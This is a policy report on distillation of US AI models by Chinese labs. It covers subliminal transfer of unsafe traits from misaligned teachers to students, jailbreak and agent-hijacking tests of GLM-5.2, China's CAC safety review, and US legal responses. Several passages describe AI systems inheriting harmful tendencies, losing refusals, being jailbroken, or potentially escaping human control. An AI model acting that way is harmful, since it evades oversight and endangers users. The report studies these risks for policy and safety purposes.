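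A student trained on step-by-step reasoning from a misaligned teacher, meaning one with harmful tendencies, also became misaligned, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless.

The effect depends on the two models sharing a base model. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Let the student start with weights θ and the teacher have weights θ + d, where d is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where J records how much each output moves when each weight moves. A small training step to close that gap changes the student's weights by

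s = ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · s = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher and usually moves it closer, whatever the prompt was about. If the two models started from different weights, d isn't small and the argument doesn't hold.

A copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on numbers written by another copy picked up its preferences, but Qwen2.5 trained on such numbers did not. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could also pass preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had built both from the same partly trained model.

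König and colleagues used the effect to measure how far unsafe behaviour spreads. They adjusted the teachers' internal signals to suppress refusals, after which the teachers gave unsafe answers to 97 and 92 of the 100 harmful requests. Students trained on these teachers' answers to harmless prompts gave unsafe answers to 33 and 60 of the requests. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe habits also spread between AI agents through filtered data, raising the rate of unsafe behaviour by 34 percentage points in one setting and 20 in another. The results varied a lot between training runs.

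It is not clear how much of this would happen in a commercial laboratory. Most of these experiments on open-weight models used LoRA, which saves computing power by training only a small addition to a model's weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on how the test began. After one Qwen model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, about 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves, compared with 9 per cent before. When the test left out the standard introduction used in the training examples, the figure was only 13 per cent. Nief and colleagues could not check OpenAI's models in the same way, because OpenAI does not say how its fine-tuning service works.

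As far as anyone has shown, Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek's models do not share a base model with Claude. Hidden traits, good or bad, would so be unlikely to pass from Claude to them through unrelated text, and a lab could not count on its model picking up Claude's caution by training on code Claude wrote. Hidden traits are more likely to pass when a company fine-tunes Qwen on the outputs of another model built from the same version of Qwen.

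### Dangerous abilities from harmless exchanges

Anthropic's September report says that in the company's own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities, even when the harvested exchanges contained "little about those subjects". This claim is more worrying than the loss of refusals.

This is plausible. A student has usually already been trained on a great deal of biology and computer security, and better reasoning might help it use that knowledge. But Anthropic has published almost nothing about its method. The report omits the names of the teacher and student, the number of exchanges, the test and the scores. It also doesn't define "little". If 1 per cent of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba concerned hacking, that would still be about 1.5 million examples. Anthropic may have good reasons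 to withhold details of dangerous tests, but it could probably publish the size of the effect without helping anyone build a weapon.

The closest published experiment is in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which found that a stronger model's harmless answers about chemistry could improve open-weight models' performance on dangerous chemistry tasks. This result supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's, because the harmless answers were still about chemistry.

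The Decoder's news report *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested almost the opposite about Kimi K3, which did much worse at hacking than the best American models. It points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. If Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, the training set would have contained plenty of programming but very little hacking, which could explain the weakness. This inference was The Decoder's own and did not come from UK AISI or CAISI.

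If Anthropic is right that general reasoning carries over into hacking, blocking the hacking answers should protect less than The Decoder supposes. Both could be partly right if K3 gained some hacking ability from Claude's reasoning but would have gained more from examples of attacks. Alternatively, Moonshot may have given K3 little practice at hacking, which would produce the same scores without any copying.

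CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the blocked-outputs explanation. The joint advisory also accuses GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai (Zhipu), of distilling American models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) in overall ability and to Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. This put it about six months behind the American models overall but only about four months behind in hacking. If blocked answers were holding back the copiers, we would expect their hacking to lag further than their overall ability. These comparisons are rough, however, and Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 on its own hacking tasks.

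### GLM-5.2 and later safety training

The same assessment also offers evidence against the claim that distilled models arrive without safeguards. CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an AI agent, and none of them worked on GLM-5.2. When CAISI's software kept adapting its attacks to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI's overall judgement was that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

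GLM-5.2's safeguards had large gaps. It never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step, without saying that the purpose was malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Filters probably explain some of the difference from the American models, because CAISI tested those with filters on and GLM-5.2 without any. The comparison with other Chinese models is fairer because CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 without filters.

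CAISI's assessment doesn't discuss distillation, and nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of GLM-5.2's training data came from American models. If much of it did, a distilled model can have reasonably good protection against jailbreaks. If very little did, an accusation of distillation is a poor guide to how a company's models will behave. Either way, reviewers can't assume from an accusation of copying that a Chinese model is unprotected.

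GLM-5.2's resistance most likely comes from Z.ai's own safety training, though CAISI did not investigate this. DeepSeek's openly distilled models show how much such training can add. R1 went through a stage of safety training based on 106,000 prompts, but according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek documented no such stage for the smaller Qwen and Llama models that it trained on R1's answers. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) tested six of these smaller models on identifying risky content in Chinese. They averaged 74.0 per cent, compared with 76.2 for the models they were built from, and rose to 83.1 after the researchers gave them safety training. On this test, safety training raised the average by much more than distillation had lowered it, but recognising risky content is easier than reliably refusing to produce it.

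The experiments support a weaker claim than Anthropic's. A student that learns from harmless text has no good way to acquire its teacher's refusals, and the training may weaken the refusals it already had. Such weakening is common in fine-tuning generally, and a developer willing to pay for the work can repair at least some of the damage before release, whether or not it used false accounts to get its data.

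With an open-weight model, though, the developer's repair may not last. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 and fine-tunes it on its own customer-service records could unintentionally weaken the refusals that CAISI measured, and might never test for this.

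## China's own safety review and what its developers publish

Chinese developers train their models to refuse some requests partly because the law requires it. Since August 2023, anyone offering a chatbot to the public in mainland China has had to follow rules on the chatbot's training data and answers, and most large services must also go through a review by the CAC. That review concentrates on political and social content and hardly covers the hacking and weapons abilities that CAISI and UK AISI look for.

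### Filing a service with the CAC

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set the basic rules. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to produce text, images or other content for the mainland public. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values", prevent discrimination, and use data and foundation models "that have lawful sources". A foundation model is a general model that a company adapts for a particular product. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

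Filing sounds like sending in a form, but officials can turn a service down. A guide from the Guangzhou city government describes the steps:

1. The company gets a form from the provincial office of the CAC.
2. It assesses its own service and writes a safety report.
3. It submits the report with its user agreement, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the service. If the service fails, the company changes the model or the documents and applies again.
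5. The national CAC reviews everything a second time and, if satisfied, issues a filing number and publishes it.

An app that only calls a model someone else has already filed can use a shorter procedure called registration, which requires no safety report. By 1 November 2025, companies had filed 611 services and registered 306 apps, according to gmt8press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025).

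The company also gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters and one without. This is a strength of the Chinese system because officials can tell whether the model refused a request or a filter blocked it, even if the developer never publishes the weights.

### The tests and pass marks

TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, first set out the details of the assessment in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The document became a national standard, GB/T 45654, which China's market regulator, SAMR, issued as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and which took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means that the standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But its introduction says it supports the filing process, so a company that ignored it would be taking a risk.

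The company writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000 to cover 31 listed risks, another 500 that the model should refuse, and 500 that it should answer. This last group has to include questions about China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to talk about China at all. Testers then check samples of the answers and the training data:

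| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% each time |
| Refuses what it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
| Refuses what it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |

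The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter. It still allows 100 unsafe answers in 1,000, and it is an average across very different risks. For example, the standard requires only 20 questions on disclosing other people's trade secrets. They make up 1 per cent of a 2,000-question bank, so a chatbot that got them all wrong would lose about one percentage point.

The standard also sets rules on where training data comes from. Before collecting data from a source such as a website, developers must sample it, and they may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must follow the licence for open-source data, have a contract for data they buy, and have a record of users' consent before using their conversations. They may use foreign data if they combine it with a reasonable amount of Chinese data, though the standard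 gives no ratio. According to a note to CSET's translation, the stricter parts may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies release new models so quickly.

### Foreign foundation models

In 2024 TC260 told providers that built on another company's foundation model to use a filed one. That would have excluded Llama unless Meta had filed it in China. The 2025 standard has no such clause, and neither it nor the Interim Measures expressly bans foreign or unfiled foundation models. The model must have a lawful source, which rules out stolen weights, but an open-weight model used within its licence ought to qualify. Since registration is only for apps that call a filed model, a company using Llama would presumably have to complete the full filing for its service.

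Officials may be stricter in practice than the written rules. Peking University's registration form for its own AI projects asks for the name of any base model, whether it is domestic or foreign, and whether it has a filing number. This suggests that people still expect to be asked whether a base model is foreign, although the form is not the CAC's and asking about foreign models does not amount to banning them.

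If Anthropic is right that Moonshot secretly passed some Kimi users' requests to Claude, a foreign model, Moonshot may have broken Chinese rules as well as Anthropic's. SAMR says a provider must give users summary information about the models behind its service, and the Interim Measures prohibit illegally providing users' input to others. The Measures also allow the authorities to block foreign services that break the rules.

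### Whether a developer has to name its teacher

A companion standard on training data, GB/T 45652 (2025), requires developers that collect text from a generative AI service for fine-tuning to record the provider, the version and the date. A developer without that record fails the standard's check. The standard also explicitly mentions distillation data and recommends, but does not require, that developers check it for examples that conflict with human values.

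If Alibaba trained Qwen on Claude's answers in 2026 and followed the standard, it has a file that names Anthropic and lists the versions of Claude it used. Alibaba and Xiaomi, both of which Anthropic has accused, helped draft the standard.

The public has no right to see that file. Under the Interim Measures, officials can require a provider to explain where its training data came from, but they must keep commercial secrets confidential. SAMR only recommends that a provider tell the public which foundation model it uses, and doesn't mention teacher models. CAISI, or a foreign company considering Qwen, would have to ask Alibaba for this information.

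The file could also be incomplete. The standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public, so it may not cover text from an open-weight model that the developer ran on its own computers. A laboratory that bought answers through a transfer station may not know which model produced them.

The standards might prohibit unauthorised distillation. They bar developers from collecting data that others have "expressly declared may not be collected". Their examples are websites that block automated collection and people who refuse to share their personal information, but Anthropic arguably makes the same kind of declaration in its terms. The CAC is not publicly known to have applied the clause this way, and it has little reason to start while Chinese ministries are defending distillation against American complaints.

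### What the review leaves out

The 31 risks cover banned political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None specifically covers biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or a model that escapes human control. A question about making a bomb might fall under terrorism or the catch-all for illegal content. Even then, the test checks only whether the answer contains forbidden material and doesn't measure how much the model could help a capable attacker.

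The 2024 document told providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. It included no tests for these abilities, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

China's safety review also places little emphasis on jailbreaks. Providers must monitor for malicious input, but the pass marks apply to the company's own test questions. A model could refuse 95 per cent of those and still be as easy to jailbreak as DeepSeek's R1-0528 was when CAISI tested it.

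The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so the PLA's internal systems are exempt too. The law firm Han Kun (2023) cautioned that a trial version with enough outside users may still count as a public service, and so may a model sold to a business that uses it to answer its own customers.

But a laboratory can use a model internally without filing anything, however capable the model is. This gap will matter more as developers use their models to build the next ones. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese debate. The Measures would not require Zhipu to have such a model assessed before using it to build its successor.

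Neither the Measures nor the standard mentions publishing a model's weights. Both cover services, so the rules for Moonshot's Kimi chatbot don't clearly apply to putting K3 online for anyone to download. For AI that runs on a phone or other device, the standard requires the provider to include a safety module with a keyword filter and keep it up to date. Someone who downloads K3's weights gets no such module. The Measures apply to a Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on the weights, but not to a company that only uses them internally.

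### Official concern about loss of control

Other official documents treat these dangers more seriously. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 with the CAC's guidance, discusses loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that flaws in an open-weight model can spread to products built on it. But the framework is guidance and sets no pass marks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks when Anthropic researchers warned in September 2026 that AI could escape control and cause human extinction.

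On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning, in an essay signed Qing Yuan, that the most advanced models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. According to the essay, AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage in a shorter article eleven days later.

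jacquesthibs reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, with no suggestion that AI is rapidly improving itself.

The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay, much of which is about poor countries' lack of access to AI, slow international rule-making and unilateral export controls. The essay calls for red lines, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, but not for slower development. It is good evidence that the Party is willing to air this worry in one of its most important journals, but weak evidence that the CAC will soon test for loss of control. A bank of 2,000 questions is a traditional assessment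 method, and the essay does concede that such methods struggle to predict what advanced AI agents can do.

On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover models still in development, which the CAC's filing process does not.

### How Chinese developers' disclosures compare

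The newest independent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven outside experts, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. These are the grades for the American and Chinese ones:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba | DeepSeek |
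|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | D− | D− | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F | C− | C− | D− |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D | D− | D− | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance | B | C | C− | D+ | F | F | D− | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | D | D | D− |

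Z.ai and Alibaba did best on current harms, where they beat Meta and xAI. That category includes models' scores on standard safety benchmarks. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders can examine a model before release.

None of the three has published a full safety framework, the document in which a developer says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Z.ai has the least excuse, because under its earlier name, Zhipu, it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, which called for such a framework by February 2025. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own efforts, and they called leaving existential safety entirely to the government "complete passivity".

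The index somewhat favours Western companies. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing cover whether a company has signed or joined something, including a European code of practice, a G7 reporting scheme and the institute's own survey. Chinese companies have less reason to take part in most of these. But that can't explain the failing grades for risk assessment, which depend on whether a company tests its models for danger and lets others test them too.

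The Chinese companies also differ from one another. Z.ai answered the survey, and the reviewers found it more transparent than Alibaba and DeepSeek. Those two didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), but neither did xAI or the French company Mistral. The reviewers still gave Alibaba credit for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D to F in the six months before the July index, even though its paper in Nature had included detailed safety results for R1. The index doesn't rate Moonshot, which reported no safety tests when it launched K3 but included a hacking evaluation in its later technical report.

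There is little sign that these companies arranged most of the outside testing of their models. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and K3 only after people could use them. OpenAI, by contrast, got the highest score for risk assessment partly because it works with a range of outside testers.

Chinese research organisations have done some of the testing that the companies don't report. In July 2025 Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models that were recent at the time but are old now. It found none past a red line, but couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow lines for biology and chemistry. Any Chinese developer that wanted to test for dangerous abilities would have had a method available in Chinese.

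Chinese developers often disclose more than American ones about how they build their models, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Moonshot with K3. Anthropic publishes neither Claude's weights nor a comparable account of its training. The Straits Times reports that Chinese developers promote open weights partly by arguing that security teams can inspect and modify them. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers publishing weights or training methods, though developers may get some credit for it under an indicator on support for outside safety research.

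### Why the safety reporting is thin

A developer that secretly trained on Claude's answers has a reason to say little about its training data, and might be reluctant to let outside testers see its training records or talk to its staff. But secret training is a poor explanation for not reporting whether a model can help build a weapon. Moonshot, for example, could publish K3's scores on dangerous biology questions without disclosing whether K3 was trained on another model's answers.

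The companies' behaviour doesn't fit this explanation very well either. Anthropic has accused Z.ai and DeepSeek, yet Z.ai answered the survey and DeepSeek published unflattering jailbreak results. Mistral, which Anthropic hasn't accused, got the lowest score in the index, below all three Chinese companies.

Regulation seems to explain more. A Chinese company writes its safety report for the CAC, on subjects the CAC chooses, and nobody requires the company to publish it. American companies respond to regulation too. The Future of Life Institute notes that they published fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. But no law held them to their pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs.

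Seriously testing whether a model helps with biological weapons is also expensive, since it needs specialists and can take months. That might excuse a small laboratory, but not Alibaba. Its reasons may be more commercial, since customers choose models by benchmark scores and price, and few ask for a biosecurity evaluation. jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match human abilities but don't yet take seriously the idea of systems far beyond them. A company that thinks this way will see little point in testing for loss of control.

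Regulation and habit therefore probably account for most of the missing safety results, while borrowing may help explain the missing information about training data. The planned legislation could test this explanation. If Beijing required developers to publish results on dangerous abilities, a company that had withheld them only out of habit could comply fairly easily. A company that had used Claude through false accounts would find it much harder to accept a rule requiring it to name its teacher models.

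## How governments have responded

No government outside China can easily make Alibaba or Moonshot name the models they learned from. The United States has instead tried to make copying harder and threatened to punish it. But by mid-November 2026, Congress had passed no law on distillation, and Washington had not sanctioned any laboratory for it.

### Warnings and advice

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sent federal agencies NSTM-4, a memorandum on distillation. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, the government committed to tell American AI companies who was copying their models and how, help the companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren found the last commitment "borderline funny" because the government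 had promised only to explore measures, not take any. Defense One (2026) noted that the memorandum named no companies.

Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, wrote that distillation lets foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the security industry association ASIS International. The published experiments suggest that much of this loss can be unintentional.

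The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June a presidential memorandum directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies to prevent the theft and copying of advanced models (Government Executive, 2026).

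The joint advisory of September, which accused six Chinese companies, also gave American companies advice. NSA, CISA and FBI made three recommendations:

1. Look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use as much as they are allowed, or subscriptions with unusually heavy use.
2. Subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that they are worth less as training data.
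3. Share information among model developers, cloud providers and resellers, because a campaign spread across several of them may look harmless to each.

Antitrust law complicates the third recommendation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, through which companies have exchanged some information. But Bloomberg reported in April that the three were limiting what they shared because they weren't sure how much the law allows competitors to tell each other. Just Security argues that sharing narrow details, such as the signs of a fraudulent account network, would probably be legal, but that cautious company lawyers will want more certainty. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue a joint statement, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014, and that Congress then write the protection into law.

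### Bills and sanctions

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), introduced on 15 April, according to The Next Web. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign companies had run extraction campaigns and who had supplied their false accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers, and a committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply companies on the Entity List with American technology. The bill would also let the president freeze the attackers' property in the United States.

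Officials would also have to report how much distillation contributed to each company's models. Just Security, which supports the bill, considers this particularly important because "the public record does not yet show" it. The joint advisory later called distillation the core of these companies' work but did not publish evidence of how much it contributed.

*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, a student journal article (Hansen, 2026), was still urging Congress on 15 November to pass H.R. 8283. The measure could pass as part of the annual defence bill, to which Congress often attaches other legislation. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), but House and Senate negotiators had not released a final text by the start of December.

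The AI Cyber Defense Act, a milder bipartisan bill, came out in October. It would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by companies from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

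The administration has come close to imposing sanctions. In mid-June Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had been due to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but that the administration held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. On 21 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on laboratories that had built their models on "theft". He said the government was finding watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones. Such watermarks would be better evidence than account logs because they would show that the American models' answers had reached the training data, but Bessent gave no examples in his quoted remarks. The October sanctions over the Google trade-secret case were unrelated to distillation.

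Zhipu's experience gives some reason to doubt that the Entity List would be enough to deter distillation. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. If Anthropic and the three agencies are right, Zhipu went on to distil American models. But it had little to gain from stopping, since it was already listed for something else. A company that isn't yet listed might take the threat of listing more seriously.

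### The chip rule of November

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against Chinese companies using American chips abroad. The United States had already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the House had passed a bill to close this gap and that senators were also seeking tougher legislation.

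Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the rule works. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies, or companies from certain other countries, with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

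12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on 512 chips with about the same score, which would have been under the limit, but the 2,048 chips used for V3's main training run would have exceeded it. Data centres that were over the limit when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials think buyers are more likely to pass the chips on.

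In January, however, the same department had made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse a licence with a case-by-case review.

Chip controls limit how much a laboratory can train, whether on its own data or on data from Claude. They may also make copying more attractive, because taking good answers from another company's model saves the computing time needed to find them. The November rule also formally repealed a January 2025 control on exporting certain model weights, which the administration had already said it would not enforce. The repeal matters little for theft, because people who steal weights would not have sought an export licence.

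### What existing law covers

An American company that wants to sue over copied answers can try contract, computer-access, copyright or trade-secret law.

A breach of contract claim is the simplest legal option. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, and from opening accounts under false names. In 2022, on fairly similar facts, a federal court ruled that the analytics company hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using false accounts. hiQ then accepted a judgment of $500,000. But it may be hard to show that a distiller agreed to the terms. The party that did is often a transfer station, which resells access to the model, and a laboratory that bought transcripts from a vendor may never have agreed to anything. The model's owner would also have to prove its loss and collect the money, which would be easier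 from Alibaba, with its American operations and investors, than from DeepSeek.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. Just Security suggests that it may fit better than trade-secret law, because the campaigns used false credentials to get around restrictions. However, the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that someone entitled to obtain information does not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Training on answers obtained through a valid account is therefore probably not a computer crime, even if the terms of service forbid it. A company would have a much better case against someone who used a stolen access key or opened new accounts after being banned.

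Copyright offers the least protection. American copyright law covers only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), so an answer that Claude wrote may have no copyright owner. OpenAI's terms also give its customers any rights the company has in the answers they receive.

Prosecutors used trade-secret law to convict Linwei Ding, who took confidential files from Google. A model's answers are much harder to call secret, because the company sells them to almost anyone. Just Security calls it an open question whether a large collection of answers could qualify as a trade secret. The case for protecting a model's hidden reasoning is stronger, because the provider tries to keep it from customers. The Defend Trade Secrets Act also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. But the Act allows reverse engineering, and a defendant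 could argue that questioning a model and studying its answers is reverse engineering.

Prosecutors could bring charges under the computer-access and trade-secret laws, but they would struggle to arrest anyone who stayed in China. This is the main reason Just Security prefers sanctions, which require no arrest or trial. The standard of proof is also lower, since officials can put a company on the Entity List if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it acted against American security or foreign-policy interests.

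### Talks with China

Chinese officials defended distillation at the July talks in Chengdu and again after the joint advisory, when they also threatened countermeasures. According to Just Security, Beijing's most effective countermeasure would be to restrict exports of critical minerals. American AI laboratories sell so little in China that punishing them directly would achieve less.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed more on AI safety than on copying. In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said the presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent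 says* (2026). In the remarks quoted there, he mentioned no agreement on distillation or on testing AI models, but said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

Other reports of the meeting are less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, which may just be a looser description of the military agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on its risks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained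 unresolved. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek in other countries

Other governments acted against DeepSeek much sooner than the United States acted on distillation, but for different reasons. The best-known decisions date from the months after R1's release:

| Place | Action in 2025 | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January: data-protection authority barred DeepSeek from processing Italians' data | Privacy |
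| Australia | February: ban on federal government devices | National security |
| Taiwan | Early in the year: ban for government bodies | Information security |
| South Korea | February: halt to new downloads of the app, lifted in April | Privacy |
| Germany | June: Berlin's data-protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal | Privacy |
| Italy | June: competition authority opened an inquiry into warnings about false answers | Consumer protection |
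| Czech Republic | July: ban in state administration | Cybersecurity |

The privacy cases were mostly about where users' data went. South Korea's regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Officials called the bans on government use security measures, but they had a similar worry, that DeepSeek or the Chinese state could read what civil servants typed.

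Only the Italian competition inquiry was about the model's answers, and it concerned false statements, not help with weapons or hacking. None of these decisions depended on whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI.

Users can keep their prompts from reaching DeepSeek by running R1's weights on a computer outside China, but they then lose DeepSeek's filter, which stopped most jailbreaks in the company's own tests. A government that blocks the app to protect its citizens' data may therefore lead some of them to use a less safe version of the model.

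### Whether penalties would work

Supporters of penalties say that companies cannot solve the problem alone, because a laboratory loses almost nothing when Anthropic closes a false account. A Just Security article proposes penalties that increase in stages. The government would start with the Entity List, then sanction individual researchers and the people running the transfer stations, and freeze the laboratories' own property only if they continued. At each stage, it would specify what a laboratory must do to have the penalties lifted.

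Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that China could stay six to twelve months behind American companies for 5 to 10 per cent of what they spend, then overtake them if the American market faltered. He gave no source for those percentages in the interview, and the idea of a national plan fits poorly with the original engineering that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published.

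In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that the US government should punish the fraud but leave distillation alone. He says that every AI laboratory distils models, and that nobody could enforce a ban because any customer can turn the answers they receive into training data. He also thinks that much of China's recent progress came from its laboratories' own research, so stopping the fraud would "slow, not stop" it.

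H.R. 8283 may not draw the line as clearly. Critics cited in a Taiwanese report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), object that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which companies write themselves and can change at any time. For example, a company could forbid customers to publish test results to avoid unflattering comparisons, and the government should not base sanctions on a rule like that. The critics want the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of its evidence against each company it names, so that the list does not rest on AI companies' unverified claims.

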